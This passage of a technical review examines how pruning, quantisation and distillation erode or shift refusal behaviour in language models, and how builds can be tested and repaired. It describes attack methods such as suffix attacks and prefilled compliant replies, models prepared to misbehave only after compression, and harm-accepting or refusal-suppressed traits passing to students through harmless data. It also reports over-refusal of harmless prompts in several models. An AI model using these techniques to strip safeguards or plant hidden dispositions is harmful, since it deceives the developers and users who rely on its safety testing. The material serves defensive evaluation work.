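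Scoring weights on refused requests preserved more resistance to suffixes in both models but made little difference on plain requests. The benefit may be smaller in practice because the refused requests and the test requests came from the same collection. Each percentage point also represents only one prompt. Deleting the smallest weights, which requires no sample text, did the most damage to Llama-2, so an unsuitable sample is not the only way to lose refusals.

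Chhabra and Khalili connect the loss of refusals to the refusal direction. In four of the five pruned models, the most effective refusal direction moved to a different layer or token position, which didn't happen in any of the quantised models. But the models in which it moved didn't consistently lose more refusals. The direction stayed in place in the Llama-3 model pruned on general instructions, yet that model lost more refusals than the Llama-3 model in which the direction moved.

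### Removing whole layers

Depth pruning deletes entire layers, which saves memory and time without special software. A common rule, called Block Influence, scores each layer by

1 − cos(input, output),

where cos is the cosine similarity between the activations entering and leaving the layer. If a layer turns activations of (1, 0) into (1, 0.1), its score is about 0.005. If it turns them into (1, 1), its score is about 0.29. The rule deletes the layers with the lowest scores. It measures how much a layer changes the activations and ignores what the change is for, so a layer that adds a small but decisive push towards refusing could score low.

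In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The original models refused between 66% and 97% of 100 unsafe prompts, and the pruned ones refused between 29% and 51%. Refusals fell even though the sample text used to score the layers, unusually, included 21 examples out of 126 from a set that mixed harmful and harmless requests.

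The pruned models also lost most of their other abilities. The table shows how much of each original score remained, after correction for guessing.

| Model | Layers deleted | Function calling | Mathematics | Structured output | Following instructions | Knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0% | 7% | 6% | 43% | −5% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 20% | 24% | 37% |
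| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 5% | 6% | 21% | 33% | 68% | 29% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 4% | 2% | 49% | 66% | 9% | 64% |

Correcting for chance changes the results considerably. Llama's score on four-option multiple-choice knowledge questions fell from 32% to about 24%. That is three quarters of the original score, but guessing gives 25%, so no measurable knowledge remained. The safety score has a similar floor. It averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered, so a model that answers everything gets 50%.

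Anyone who asked one of these models to call a software function or solve a school mathematics problem would have noticed that it was broken, so safety was not lost silently. However, a developer who tested only knowledge could have underestimated the damage to SmolLM2, which kept 68% of its knowledge score but 29% of its safety score. Smaller cuts did not cleanly separate the loss of safety from the loss of capability either. With one layer deleted, Llama kept at least 75% of every score except mathematics, which fell to 35%.

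Heavy pruning can also make a model look safer than it is. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorted the replies of a model that reads images and text into coherent refusals, harmful answers and incoherent output. After half the weights were pruned with Wanda, the model gave fewer harmful answers, but mainly because many more of its replies were incoherent. A test that counted only harmful answers would have recorded an improvement. After 4-bit quantisation, 33.9% of the replies were still coherent refusals and only 1.9% were incoherent.

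### What retraining brings back

Developers usually retrain a model briefly after deleting layers, a step called healing. Dhoka and colleagues used a million tokens of training text from six sets of examples, one of them for safety. The original model wrote the answers in all six sets. The researchers compared several ways of dividing the tokens among the sets. In the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, two of the figures for unsafe prompts are approximate because they are calculated from the reported safety score and the refusals of harmless prompts.

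| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 51% | 0.73 |
| Retrained, equal shares for all six sets | about 99% | 59% | 0.70 |
| Retrained, shares in proportion to the damage | about 68% | 9% | 0.80 |
| Retrained, no tokens for the safety set | 50% | 6% | 0.72 |

The original model refused half of the harmless prompts. Retraining on its own answers, mixed in equal shares, reproduced these refusals along with its refusals of unsafe prompts. For the last row, an automatic planner chose a mixture with no safety examples after short trial runs, and both refusal rates stayed low. The model in the third row was trained with a small share of safety examples, and its refusal rates fell in between.

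The three retrained versions performed almost equally well on other tasks, recovering 54–58% of the original score for function calling, 19–21% for mathematics and 66–68% for knowledge. A developer comparing these scores would have had little reason to suspect that one version refused twice as many unsafe prompts as another. The safety score would not have helped much either. It was nearly the same for the original and for the version that had lost half its refusals, because losing unwanted refusals raised the score about as much as losing wanted ones lowered it.

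SmolLM2 came closer to losing safety behaviour without capability tests revealing a problem. One retrained version recovered at least 93% of its scores for structured output, function calling and knowledge, but refused only 43% of unsafe prompts. The original must have refused at least 66%, since that was the lowest rate among the four original models. A mathematics test would still have revealed a problem, because that score had recovered to only 10%.

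The models and tests are small, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Dhoka and colleagues counted refusals by searching for 27 typical phrases. One of them labelled 240 replies by hand and agreed with the phrase search on 92% of them, so counting errors are unlikely to explain differences as large as those in the Qwen model.

### Pruning that aims at safety

The same kind of scoring can help remove harmful behaviour. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) collected safe and unsafe replies from the model itself. They calculated a Wanda score for each weight on both sets of replies, ignoring the prompts, and divided the unsafe score by the safe one. A high ratio means a weight contributes much more to unsafe replies than to safe ones. They deleted a tenth of the weights in one component of the network, recalculated the scores and repeated this until they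 had removed about 3% of all weights.

Mistral-7B's refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, and unsafe replies fell from 22.8% to 1.2%. But the model also refused 46.0% of harmless prompts, up from 22.7%, and its score on the conversation test MT-Bench fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. That is a substantial drop compared with the 0.14 points Llama-2-7B-Chat lost on the same test after 4-bit AWQ quantisation. In two larger Mistral models, refusals of harmless prompts rose by only about 8 percentage points, and MT-Bench scores fell by 0.8 to 1.1 points.

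Choosing the weights carefully was essential. When Si and colleagues deleted 3% of the weights in a single pass spread evenly over the network, the MT-Bench score fell to 2.70 and 11.2% of replies were still unsafe. Even the careful version saves very little memory, because it removes only 3% of the weights. But it shows that pruning can increase or decrease refusals, depending on which weights are removed.

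The result also depends on the model's earlier training, because a model can fall back on refusing only if it has learned to refuse. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning the weights behind harmful output raised refusal rates in models with safety training and lowered them in models without it.

A developer who wants a smaller model can instead try to protect the parts that refusals need. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, adapted a method that chooses what to skip for each batch of prompts. Their version compares the model's activations with stored records from harmful and harmless prompts. If the activations are more similar to the harmful records, the method keeps the channels (inputs to a layer) that are most active on harmful prompts and prunes only from the rest.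 The false-acceptance rate measures how often the pruned model answers a prompt that the unpruned model refused.

| Model | Share pruned | Ordinary dynamic pruning | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 15% | 29.0% | 20.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30% | 31.3% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30% | 16.9% | 9.2% |

Protection reduced the errors in every case but left many of them, especially in the Llama model. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper's text gives 35.3% and 21.6% for a comparison that its table reports as 31.3% and 25.4%. As printed, the condition for switching on the protection would select harmless prompts instead of harmful ones, presumably because of a sign error.

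Protecting a few channels works only if refusals depend on a few channels, and the evidence on this conflicts. Patel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wei and colleagues in which removing 3% of a model's parameters compromised its safety. But in the vision-language model, researchers pruned half the weights and then removed 30 components they had identified as critical for safety. The model still gave coherent refusals 32.5% of the time, almost the same as when they removed random components (32.6%).

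Training may be able to make refusals less concentrated in a few neurons. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually remove the neurons that matter most for safety while they fine-tune the model, which forces it to relearn refusals using other neurons. In four models, this made deliberate attempts to prune away safety much less effective. It might also help against accidental damage, but that would need a separate test.

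### What the distillation loss covers

An optimising pass rewrites a finished design, whereas distillation produces a new model from examples, which is more like writing a new program from a list of inputs and outputs. The new program may behave quite differently on inputs missing from the list.

The training objective makes this precise. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, train their students to minimise

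L = (1 − α) L_CE + α L_KD, with α = 0.5.

Let q(y | x) be the probability that the student gives reply y to prompt x, and p(y | x) the teacher's probability. L_CE is the average of −log q(y | x) over the prompts and reference answers in the training set, so it is small when the student finds those answers likely. L_KD is the average of

log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)

over the training prompts and the teacher's possible replies. It is zero if student and teacher give every reply the same probability. Suppose only two replies are possible, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the student gives each 0.5. Then L_KD is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

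Both averages cover only prompts in the training set. If the set contains no harmful requests, a student that refuses all such requests can have the same loss as one that refuses none. Training still affects how the student responds to harmful requests, because the same weights produce all its replies, but nothing in the loss favours safe responses to them.

### Students trained on harmless data

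The student is often a chat model that already has safety training. Budathoki and colleagues used three such students with 2 to 3 billion weights, each with a larger teacher from the same or a closely related model family. The training set, Dolly, contains about 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. They trained each student once with the special markers that chat models expect around messages and once without, and always used the markers in the safety tests. They also fine-tuned each student on the reference answers without a teacher. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

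| Student | Test | Before | Distilled, no markers | Distilled, markers | Fine-tuned without a teacher, markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
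| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |

Meanwhile, the students became more useful. Their average score for overlap with reference answers rose from 20–22 to 29–30 when they trained with markers. A developer who looked only at this score would have missed that the Llama student's compliance on HarmBench more than tripled.

The teacher doesn't seem to be the main cause of the damage, at least for Gemma and Qwen. Fine-tuning without a teacher harmed the Gemma student about as much as distillation did on SORRY-Bench, and the Qwen student about as much on both tests. Further training on harmless answers can weaken refusals by itself, and quantisation-aware training also weakened them.

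Budathoki and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the markers used for the student, but their results only partly support this. When they used markers for the student but not the teacher, the Llama student's compliance on HarmBench was 13.4%, close to the 12.2% before distillation. The large safety losses appeared when they used markers for both.

Checking whether a student has inherited its teacher's refusals requires testing both on the same prompts. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) did this with 100 harmful requests, after training each student on its teacher's answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. The Llama-2 teacher complied with 1% of the harmful requests and its student with 2%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 4% and 6%. But each student was the same model as its teacher, so it had the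 teacher's safety training from the start and was no smaller. These figures show that a little harmless training need not erase refusals, but not that a student acquires them from its teacher.

Students don't always inherit their teacher's refusals. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions because the researchers had steered it towards refusing. Its students learned its safety behaviour but not this over-refusal.

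Refusals that occur only in rare circumstances are also hard to pass on. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teachers that almost always refused when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Students trained on the teachers' written answers inherited little of this behaviour, but students trained on the teachers' probabilities could inherit substantially more, because probabilities carry information about replies the teachers didn't write. A safety behaviour that matters only on unusual prompts may therefore be lost in distillation.

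### Students of a reasoning model

The best-known distilled models come from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before answering. In early 2025 DeepSeek released six smaller models, based on Qwen and Llama, that it had trained on about 800,000 examples. R1 was a poor source of safety behaviour for these models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 had not had extensive safety training and responded harmfully to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts.

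*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared the six students with the corresponding undistilled chat models, using multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content and open questions that a model should decline. Each cell gives the result for the undistilled model, then for the student.

| Undistilled model | Risks recognised | Risky questions declined | Harmful replies |
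|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.5% → 54.4% | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 70.0% → 66.5% | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.2% → 76.5% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.6% → 81.9% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.7% → 82.1% | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.4% → 82.6% | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

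Four of the six student models became worse at recognising risks, but four also gave fewer harmful replies. The percentages imply a test set of 463 open-ended questions, so most changes in the refusal rate are too small to distinguish from noise. On this evidence, distillation from R1 did not affect refusals consistently across the students.

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) reported worse results for the R1 students. Across the 32 open models they tested, the students were consistently less safe than the models they were based on, and their family was among the three most vulnerable. Much of the disagreement may come from differences in the tests. Li and colleagues used English prompts and, for each model and test set, counted the most successful of several attacks, some of which supplied the beginning of a compliant reply. They also counted a reply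 as unsafe if the chain of thought contained harmful material, even when the final answer did not, which is a harder standard for models that write out their reasoning. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the results, though, because the three safest models were also reasoning models.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for final answers alone, the student based on Llama-3.1-8B still complied with 44% of harmful requests.

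Further training can add refusals, including refusals of harmless prompts. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), the 7-billion-weight Qwen student refused 1.6% of harmless prompts, while two versions with extra safety training refused 41.2% and 36.4%. Zhang, Lei and colleagues retrained R1 and all six students on about 50,000 examples and report 18.4% more refusals of risky questions, with little loss in reasoning. They did not test for over-refusal, so the retrained models may also refuse more harmless questions.

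### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire behaviour that its training data don't appear to contain, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, for example, then ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. The instruction isn't in the student's training data, but in some cases the student names the cat as its favourite animal much more often than it did before training.

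When Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, the effect was fragile. It depended on LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights W0 unchanged and trains two small matrices A and B, so that the model uses

W = W0 + (c/r) BA,

where c is a constant and r, the rank, limits how complex the change can be. The effect was weak when r was very low or very high, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one Qwen student, training raised the share of replies naming the wolf from 8.9% to 50.4% when the system prompt was the same as in training, but only to 12.9% when the prompt was empty.

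Refusals can weaken through similar channels. In addition to their normal teachers, König and colleagues used teachers whose refusals they had suppressed by shifting their activations. These teachers also answered only harmless prompts. König and colleagues measured how much of the damage reached the student with the ratio

(student's compliance − normal student's compliance) / (teacher's compliance − normal teacher's compliance).

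The most strongly altered Llama-2 teacher complied with 97% of harmful requests and its student with 33%, a ratio of (33 − 2)/(97 − 1), or 0.32. The Qwen2.5-7B teacher complied with 92% and its student with 60%, a ratio of 0.61. A Llama-2 teacher that complied with 45% had almost no effect on its student, which complied with 5%. The training data contained no harmful requests, so searching for them would not have revealed the problem.

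In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) found that attitudes to harm can pass between different model families. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harming people when this helped it reach a business goal, and another to avoid such risks. They then had both copies answer the same science and engineering questions and kept only the correct answers. Student models trained on these answers were tested on choices between a business goal and human safety.

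| Student | Teacher | Avoided harm | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | harm-avoiding | 58.7% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | harm-accepting | 31.0% | 57.9% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | harm-avoiding | 51.5% | 64.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | harm-accepting | 28.1% | 64.1% |

Neither accuracy nor refusal tests would have shown a developer the difference. The Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher complied with 20.5% of HarmBench requests and 42.1% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 21.0% and 48.9% for a student of the unmodified teacher. With teachers based on a Mistral model, the effect was weaker, and it was nearly absent in the Granite student.

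Small wording choices carry part of the signal. At about 2% of positions, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen excluded these positions from training, the gap between the two students shrank from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the gap.

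König and colleagues also trained small added matrices instead of all the weights, and Tang and Yen apparently did the same. Their effects might therefore weaken with full training, as the number-sequence effect did. But Tang and Yen's students came from different model families than their teacher, and subliminal learning has been less reliable in that setting, so the mechanism may be different. Safety training after distillation did not fully correct the students. It raised harm avoidance in the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher from 31.0% to 39.3%, while the student of the unmodified teacher reached 52.1% with the same training.

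## What should be checked after a model has been compressed?

For circuits, the dependable checks examined the final product, either the netlist after place-and-route or the finished chip. For a language model, the final product is the build people will run and the program that runs it. Kaya found nothing that predicted which builds would shift, and so recommends comparing every build with its original. Testing only the original is even less adequate if the file comes from a stranger, because researchers have shown that someone can prepare a model to misbehave only after it is compressed.

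The hidden failures that Kadadekar found would have passed a quality check, so Kadadekar recommends running both quality and safety tests on every build.

### The paired test

A paired test gives the original and the compressed model the same prompts and compares their replies one prompt at a time. As a worked example, the table sorts the 562 prompts from Kaya's test of Qwen2.5-3B by the judge's labels. In that test, both versions continued a compliant reply.

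| | 4-bit reply not harmful | 4-bit reply harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Original's reply not harmful | 393 | 68 |
| Original's reply harmful | 33 | 68 |

The original gave 33 + 68 = 101 harmful replies (18.0%) and the build gave 68 + 68 = 136 (24.2%). Prompts with the same label in both versions cancel out, so the paired shift depends only on the two kinds of change:

shift = (68 − 33)/562 = 6.2 percentage points.

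Let b and c be the numbers of changes in each direction and n the number of prompts. The standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(101 − 35²/562) / 562,

or about 1.8 points. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.8 to 9.7 points, almost the same as the one Kaya obtained by resampling the prompts. If the two versions had received different sets of 562 prompts, the standard error would have been about 2.4 points, and matching the paired test's precision would have taken nearly twice as many prompts for each version.

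The pairing works only if compression is the only difference between the versions. The standard chat format for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date, so Kaya fixed the date to keep the prompts identical. Kaya also compared the Q4_K_M builds with 16-bit versions running in the same program, llama.cpp. The 16-bit results differed between llama.cpp and MLX by 2.5 points for one model and 0.8 points for the other. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a tester who changed both the program and the number format could not separate their effects.

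### Why many answers change when the rate does not

A paired test also needs a null, meaning a comparison where little real change is expected, such as Kaya's 8-bit builds. In the 8-bit Qwen2.5-3B, 54 labels changed, about 29 towards harm and 25 away from it. A tester who looked only at the new harmful replies would have reported damage, even though the changes in the two directions nearly balanced.

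Changes like these happen when a model's decision is close. If it gives one next token a probability of 0.41 and another 0.40, a tiny disturbance can reverse their order, which may change the rest of the reply. Some prompts are only narrowly refused, and others only narrowly complied with. A disturbance that favours neither outcome flips similar numbers of prompts each way, whereas one that favours compliance flips more from refusal to compliance than the reverse.

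The number of changed answers is a poor warning sign by itself, because random sampling changes nearly as many answers without compression. When Kaya sampled tokens with some randomness from the original Llama-3.2-3B, two runs disagreed on 18.9% of prompts. A run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build disagreed on 19.4%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%.

Consistency across runs can still matter to someone who needs a particular request refused every time. Over three random runs per prompt, the average variance of the label rose from 0.075 to 0.103 in the Qwen model, so its 4-bit build was less consistent as well as more compliant. In the Llama model, the variance rose from 0.091 to 0.101, which is too little to distinguish from noise.

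### How small a change is small enough?

A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that a build is unchanged, because a test with twenty prompts would miss almost any shift. To claim that two versions behave alike, a tester must choose the largest acceptable difference, called the equivalence margin, before testing. Kaya chose 5 points and required the whole 90% interval for the shift to lie between −5 and +5. Llama-3.2-3B met this condition by the judge's labels when it was given the start of its reply, with an interval from −3.0 to +3.0. By the human labels, the interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7, which shows neither a shift nor equivalence.

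Showing that a compressed model is equivalent to the original takes many prompts. If compression changes 18% of labels, as in Kaya's 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, a build with no true net shift needs about 620 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. With a 2-point margin, it would need about 3,900.

A fixed margin can also be too wide when the original almost always refuses. Without a started reply, the original Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the 562 requests, and its 4-bit build did so for 4.3%. The 95% interval for this 2.7-point increase is 1.2 to 4.3 points, so the build would pass a test with a 5-point margin even though it gave 24 harmful answers instead of 9. For requests that the original nearly always refuses, the margin should be narrower, or the test should limit the ratio of the two rates.

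The test also needs harmless prompts, because a build that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful requests. These should include both plain questions and requests that merely look suspicious, since either set alone could miss a change. Llama-3.2-3B's increase in over-refusal appeared only on harmless requests written like jailbreaks. Qwen2.5-3B changed mainly on plainly worded harmless requests, where its refusal rate fell from 26.0% to 19.6%, although this drop was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

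Someone also has to check the judge's labels. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs in which the judge had given the two replies different labels, plus 25 random pairs from each group in which it had given both replies the same label. The largest of these groups contained 393 pairs, so each of its 25 labelled pairs stood for almost 16 prompts. A single pair there in which only one reply was harmful would move the estimated shift by 2.8 points. This helps explain why the interval from the human labels was so wide. Labelling more pairs from that group would narrow it with the least extra work.

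Reading replies can reveal faults that refusal rates don't measure. In the MXFP4 format, Qwen2.5-3B sometimes continued past the end of its answer and made up the user's next message. It did this in 10.5% of its replies to 200 harmless prompts, while the other builds Kaya checked in their normal formats never did. The fault remained when Kaya converted the rounded weights back to 16 bits, so it came from the weights rather than the software for running 4-bit models.

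### A screen based on the wording of refusals

Full testing of every build is expensive, so Kadadekar looked for a cheaper way to decide which ones need it. Safety-trained models tend to begin their refusals with the same few words, and the builds that had stopped refusing tended to lose this habit. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) measures the loss with four features:

- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
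- the proportion of openings that are different from one another
- the entropy of the openings, a measure of how evenly they are spread
- the average length of a refusal

If 80 of the original's 100 refusals begin alike but only 50 of the build's do, the first feature has changed by 0.3. Kadadekar rescales the size of each change so that the largest in the study counts as 1 and the smallest as 0, then adds the four together:

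RTSI = w1φ1 + w2φ2 + w3φ3 + w4φ4.

Here each φ is the rescaled change in a feature, and its weight w is proportional to how strongly that feature correlated with the loss of refusals. A build that scores below 0.10 counts as low risk.

Of the 45 builds, 23 scored below 0.10 and the other 22 went to full testing. Those 22 included all ten bad builds: the nine hidden failures and a Mistral-7B build that narrowly missed the definition of a hidden failure because its quality had fallen by 2.1 points. With only ten bad builds, catching all of them is still consistent with a true detection rate of about 72%.

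The result is also optimistic, because Kadadekar set the weights and the threshold on the same builds used to evaluate the index. Kadadekar also left out each build in turn, recalculated the weights and the rescaling from the other 44, and scored the one left out. All ten bad builds still went to testing. But Kadadekar had already chosen the four features and the threshold using all the builds, so this check does not show how the index would perform on new models.

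Because of the rescaling, adding a build whose changes were twice as large as any so far would roughly halve every other score. A build at 0.15 would drop to about 0.075 and count as low risk, even though its behaviour had not changed. Kadadekar therefore advises recalibrating the index for each new set of models and software, and does not treat a low score as proof of safety.

A simpler screen, the change in the proportion of different openings, did almost as well, catching nine of the ten bad builds by itself. The change in refusal rate caught only eight, even though a fall in refusals is part of the definition of a bad build, probably because the screen and the definition count refusals differently. All of these screens need the build's replies to harmful prompts, so a developer who calculates the index has already done much of the work of a direct test. Screening saves work mostly by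 skipping the judge and the other safety tests.

### Repairing a build with the original's answers

If a build fails, its developer can try to repair it. In Q-resafe, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, the original and the quantised model both answer the same prompts. Further training then teaches the quantised model to prefer the original's answers to its own. For a prompt with the original's answer y1 and the quantised model's answer y2, the training minimises

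−log σ(β log[π(y1)/π0(y1)] − β log[π(y2)/π0(y2)]).

Here π0 is the probability the quantised model assigned to an answer before the repair, π is the probability it assigns now, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss falls when y1 becomes more likely relative to y2. The method scores each weight by multiplying its value by the effect a small change in it would have on the loss, then updates only the highest-scoring weights.

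The repair kept the attack success rate low. A 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat repaired with harmless conversations complied with 1.8% of harmful requests, compared with 0.3% for the original model. Three other methods that trained on the same kind of conversations produced models that complied with between 16.9% and 42.5%. The table shows how the compliance rate depends on the share of weights the method is allowed to change.

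| Weights updated | Attack success rate | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| none | 42.2% | – |

Selecting which weights to update saves time but does not improve safety. Ordinary preference training without the selection gave almost the same attack success rates as Q-resafe on two kinds of quantised model, though it took three to eight times as long. Q-resafe also needed to update more than 40% of the weights, which suggests that, at least by this score, the repair does not depend on a small group of them.

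The test behind the 1.8% result was independent of the training prompts, because its harmful requests came from AdvBench and the training conversations did not. In other experiments, Chen and colleagues took ten training examples from AdvBench, but even if all ten had also appeared in the test, they would have made up less than 2% of its 520 requests. The choice of measure is a bigger concern. Attack success counts only harmful compliance, so a repaired model that refused too many harmless requests would still look good. The repaired model also scored 7.14 on the conversation test MT-Bench, compared with 6.65 for the original, so the training did more than undo the rounding.

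### Putting safety into the compression objective

The contrastive alignment loss of Wee and colleagues acts before the damage occurs. It adjusts how the model's values are scaled and rotated before rounding, using the objective

L = L_pull − αL_push.

L_pull measures how far the quantised model's predictions are from the safety-trained model's, over the 500 tokens to which the safety-trained model gives the highest probability. L_push measures how far they are from the predictions of the model before safety training, over the 500 tokens where the two reference models' predictions differ most. Subtracting L_push encourages the quantised model to move away from the model before safety training, and α sets how strongly.

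L_push can push the quantised model too far, because the distance it measures grows without limit as the model's probability for one of the untrained model's preferred tokens approaches zero. When the loss used the whole vocabulary, perplexity was 10.7 at α = 0.75 and about 69,000 at α = 1. Restricting the loss to 500 tokens kept perplexity near 8.4 at both settings.

The calibration text came from Wikipedia and contained no safety questions, so it was independent of the test, SafetyBench. However, Wee and colleagues compared values of α and numbers of tokens by their SafetyBench scores on Llama-3.1-8B, so the settings were not independent of the test, and the reported score of 60.1 is the best of these. The score was 58.1 at α = 0.5 and 59.0 at α = 1, compared with 57.5 for the best competing method. On Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B, the method beat its closest competitor by only 0.8 and 0.3 points,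 which may be a fairer guide to its benefit. Qwen2-7B also resisted attacks from AdvBench better when compressed with their method than with the competing ones, which is more direct evidence about refusals than a multiple-choice score.

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use quantisation to repair damage from earlier fine-tuning. They first train a simple classifier for each layer of the safety-trained model to separate the activations of harmful prompts from those of harmless ones. If h is the list of activations, the classifier computes w·h + b, which is positive on the harmful side. While quantising the fine-tuned model, the method keeps each layer's outputs on harmless prompts close to their old values. For harmful prompts it instead minimises

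log(1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

This is about 2.13 when the classifier's value is −2 and 0.13 when it is +2, so the method pushes harmful prompts to the side where the original model recognised them.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on data in which 5% of the examples were harmful, and its rate of harmful replies rose to 40.4%. Quantising it to 8 bits with their method lowered that rate to 7.9%, while accuracy on a knowledge test fell only from 48.0% to 47.2%. The harmful calibration prompts came from a different collection than the test prompts, so the improvement was not just a result of fitting the model to the test. But the method did train the model to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the most informative further test would use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

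When the same experiments used 4 bits for both weights and activations, the rate of harmful replies fell to 2.9%, but accuracy fell to 28.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the replies became less coherent. Tan and colleagues call this safety score meaningless. A repaired build therefore needs quality tests as well as safety tests.

### What formal verification can prove

A paired test covers only the prompts sampled, whereas a proof could cover every input in a defined set. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020), Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner developed such proofs for small quantised networks. They translated the network's exact integer arithmetic into a logical formula, then used a solver to search for any image within a given distance of a test image that would receive a different label. If none exists, the network is robust around that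 test image.

They found that robustness does not change steadily with the number of bits. Rounding a single number shows why. With one binary digit after the point, 5/16 (0.3125) becomes 1/2; with two it becomes 1/4, and with three, 3/8. A detector that should raise an alarm above 0.3 would do so with one digit or three, but not with two. Testing one version with more bits and another with fewer would miss the failure in between. A proof about the unrounded network's robustness also does not carry over to its quantised copies, since either may be robust where the other is not.

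Their largest reported experiment used a handwritten-digit classifier with 890 neurons, at 6 to 10 bits. The solver found every attack within 16 hours, with a median of 3 hours 41 minutes. The classifier needed more bits to be acceptably robust than its accuracy on ordinary images suggested, so here too a quality metric was a poor guide to another property. They also calculated the largest possible gap between the mathematics grades a network predicts for two students who differ only in gender. The gap was already substantial and grew as the number of bits fell.

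Later methods are faster. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) improved on earlier tools by several orders of magnitude. In *QVIP*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) turned the problem into a search for whole-number solutions to linear constraints. But the 2020 report also proved that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, so no method is likely to stay fast on all networks as they grow.

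Applying this to refusals would require a faster solver and a formal definition of both "every harmful request" and a reply that counts as a refusal. A formula can define "every image within this distance", but nobody has a comparable formula for either of these. A proof might still cover a narrow requirement, such as the first token the model produces after each prompt on a fixed list, but running the model on that list would answer the same question.

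### What rules and disclosures cover

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published in July 2025, describes how to meet them and sets out safety and security commitments in a separate chapter. The Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

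According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the Code must test models with methods that match the expected context of use. If most users will run a 4-bit copy, testing only the 16-bit model arguably falls short of this requirement. The institute's example measures include tools, fine-tuning and the amount of computation spent on each answer, but not the number format.

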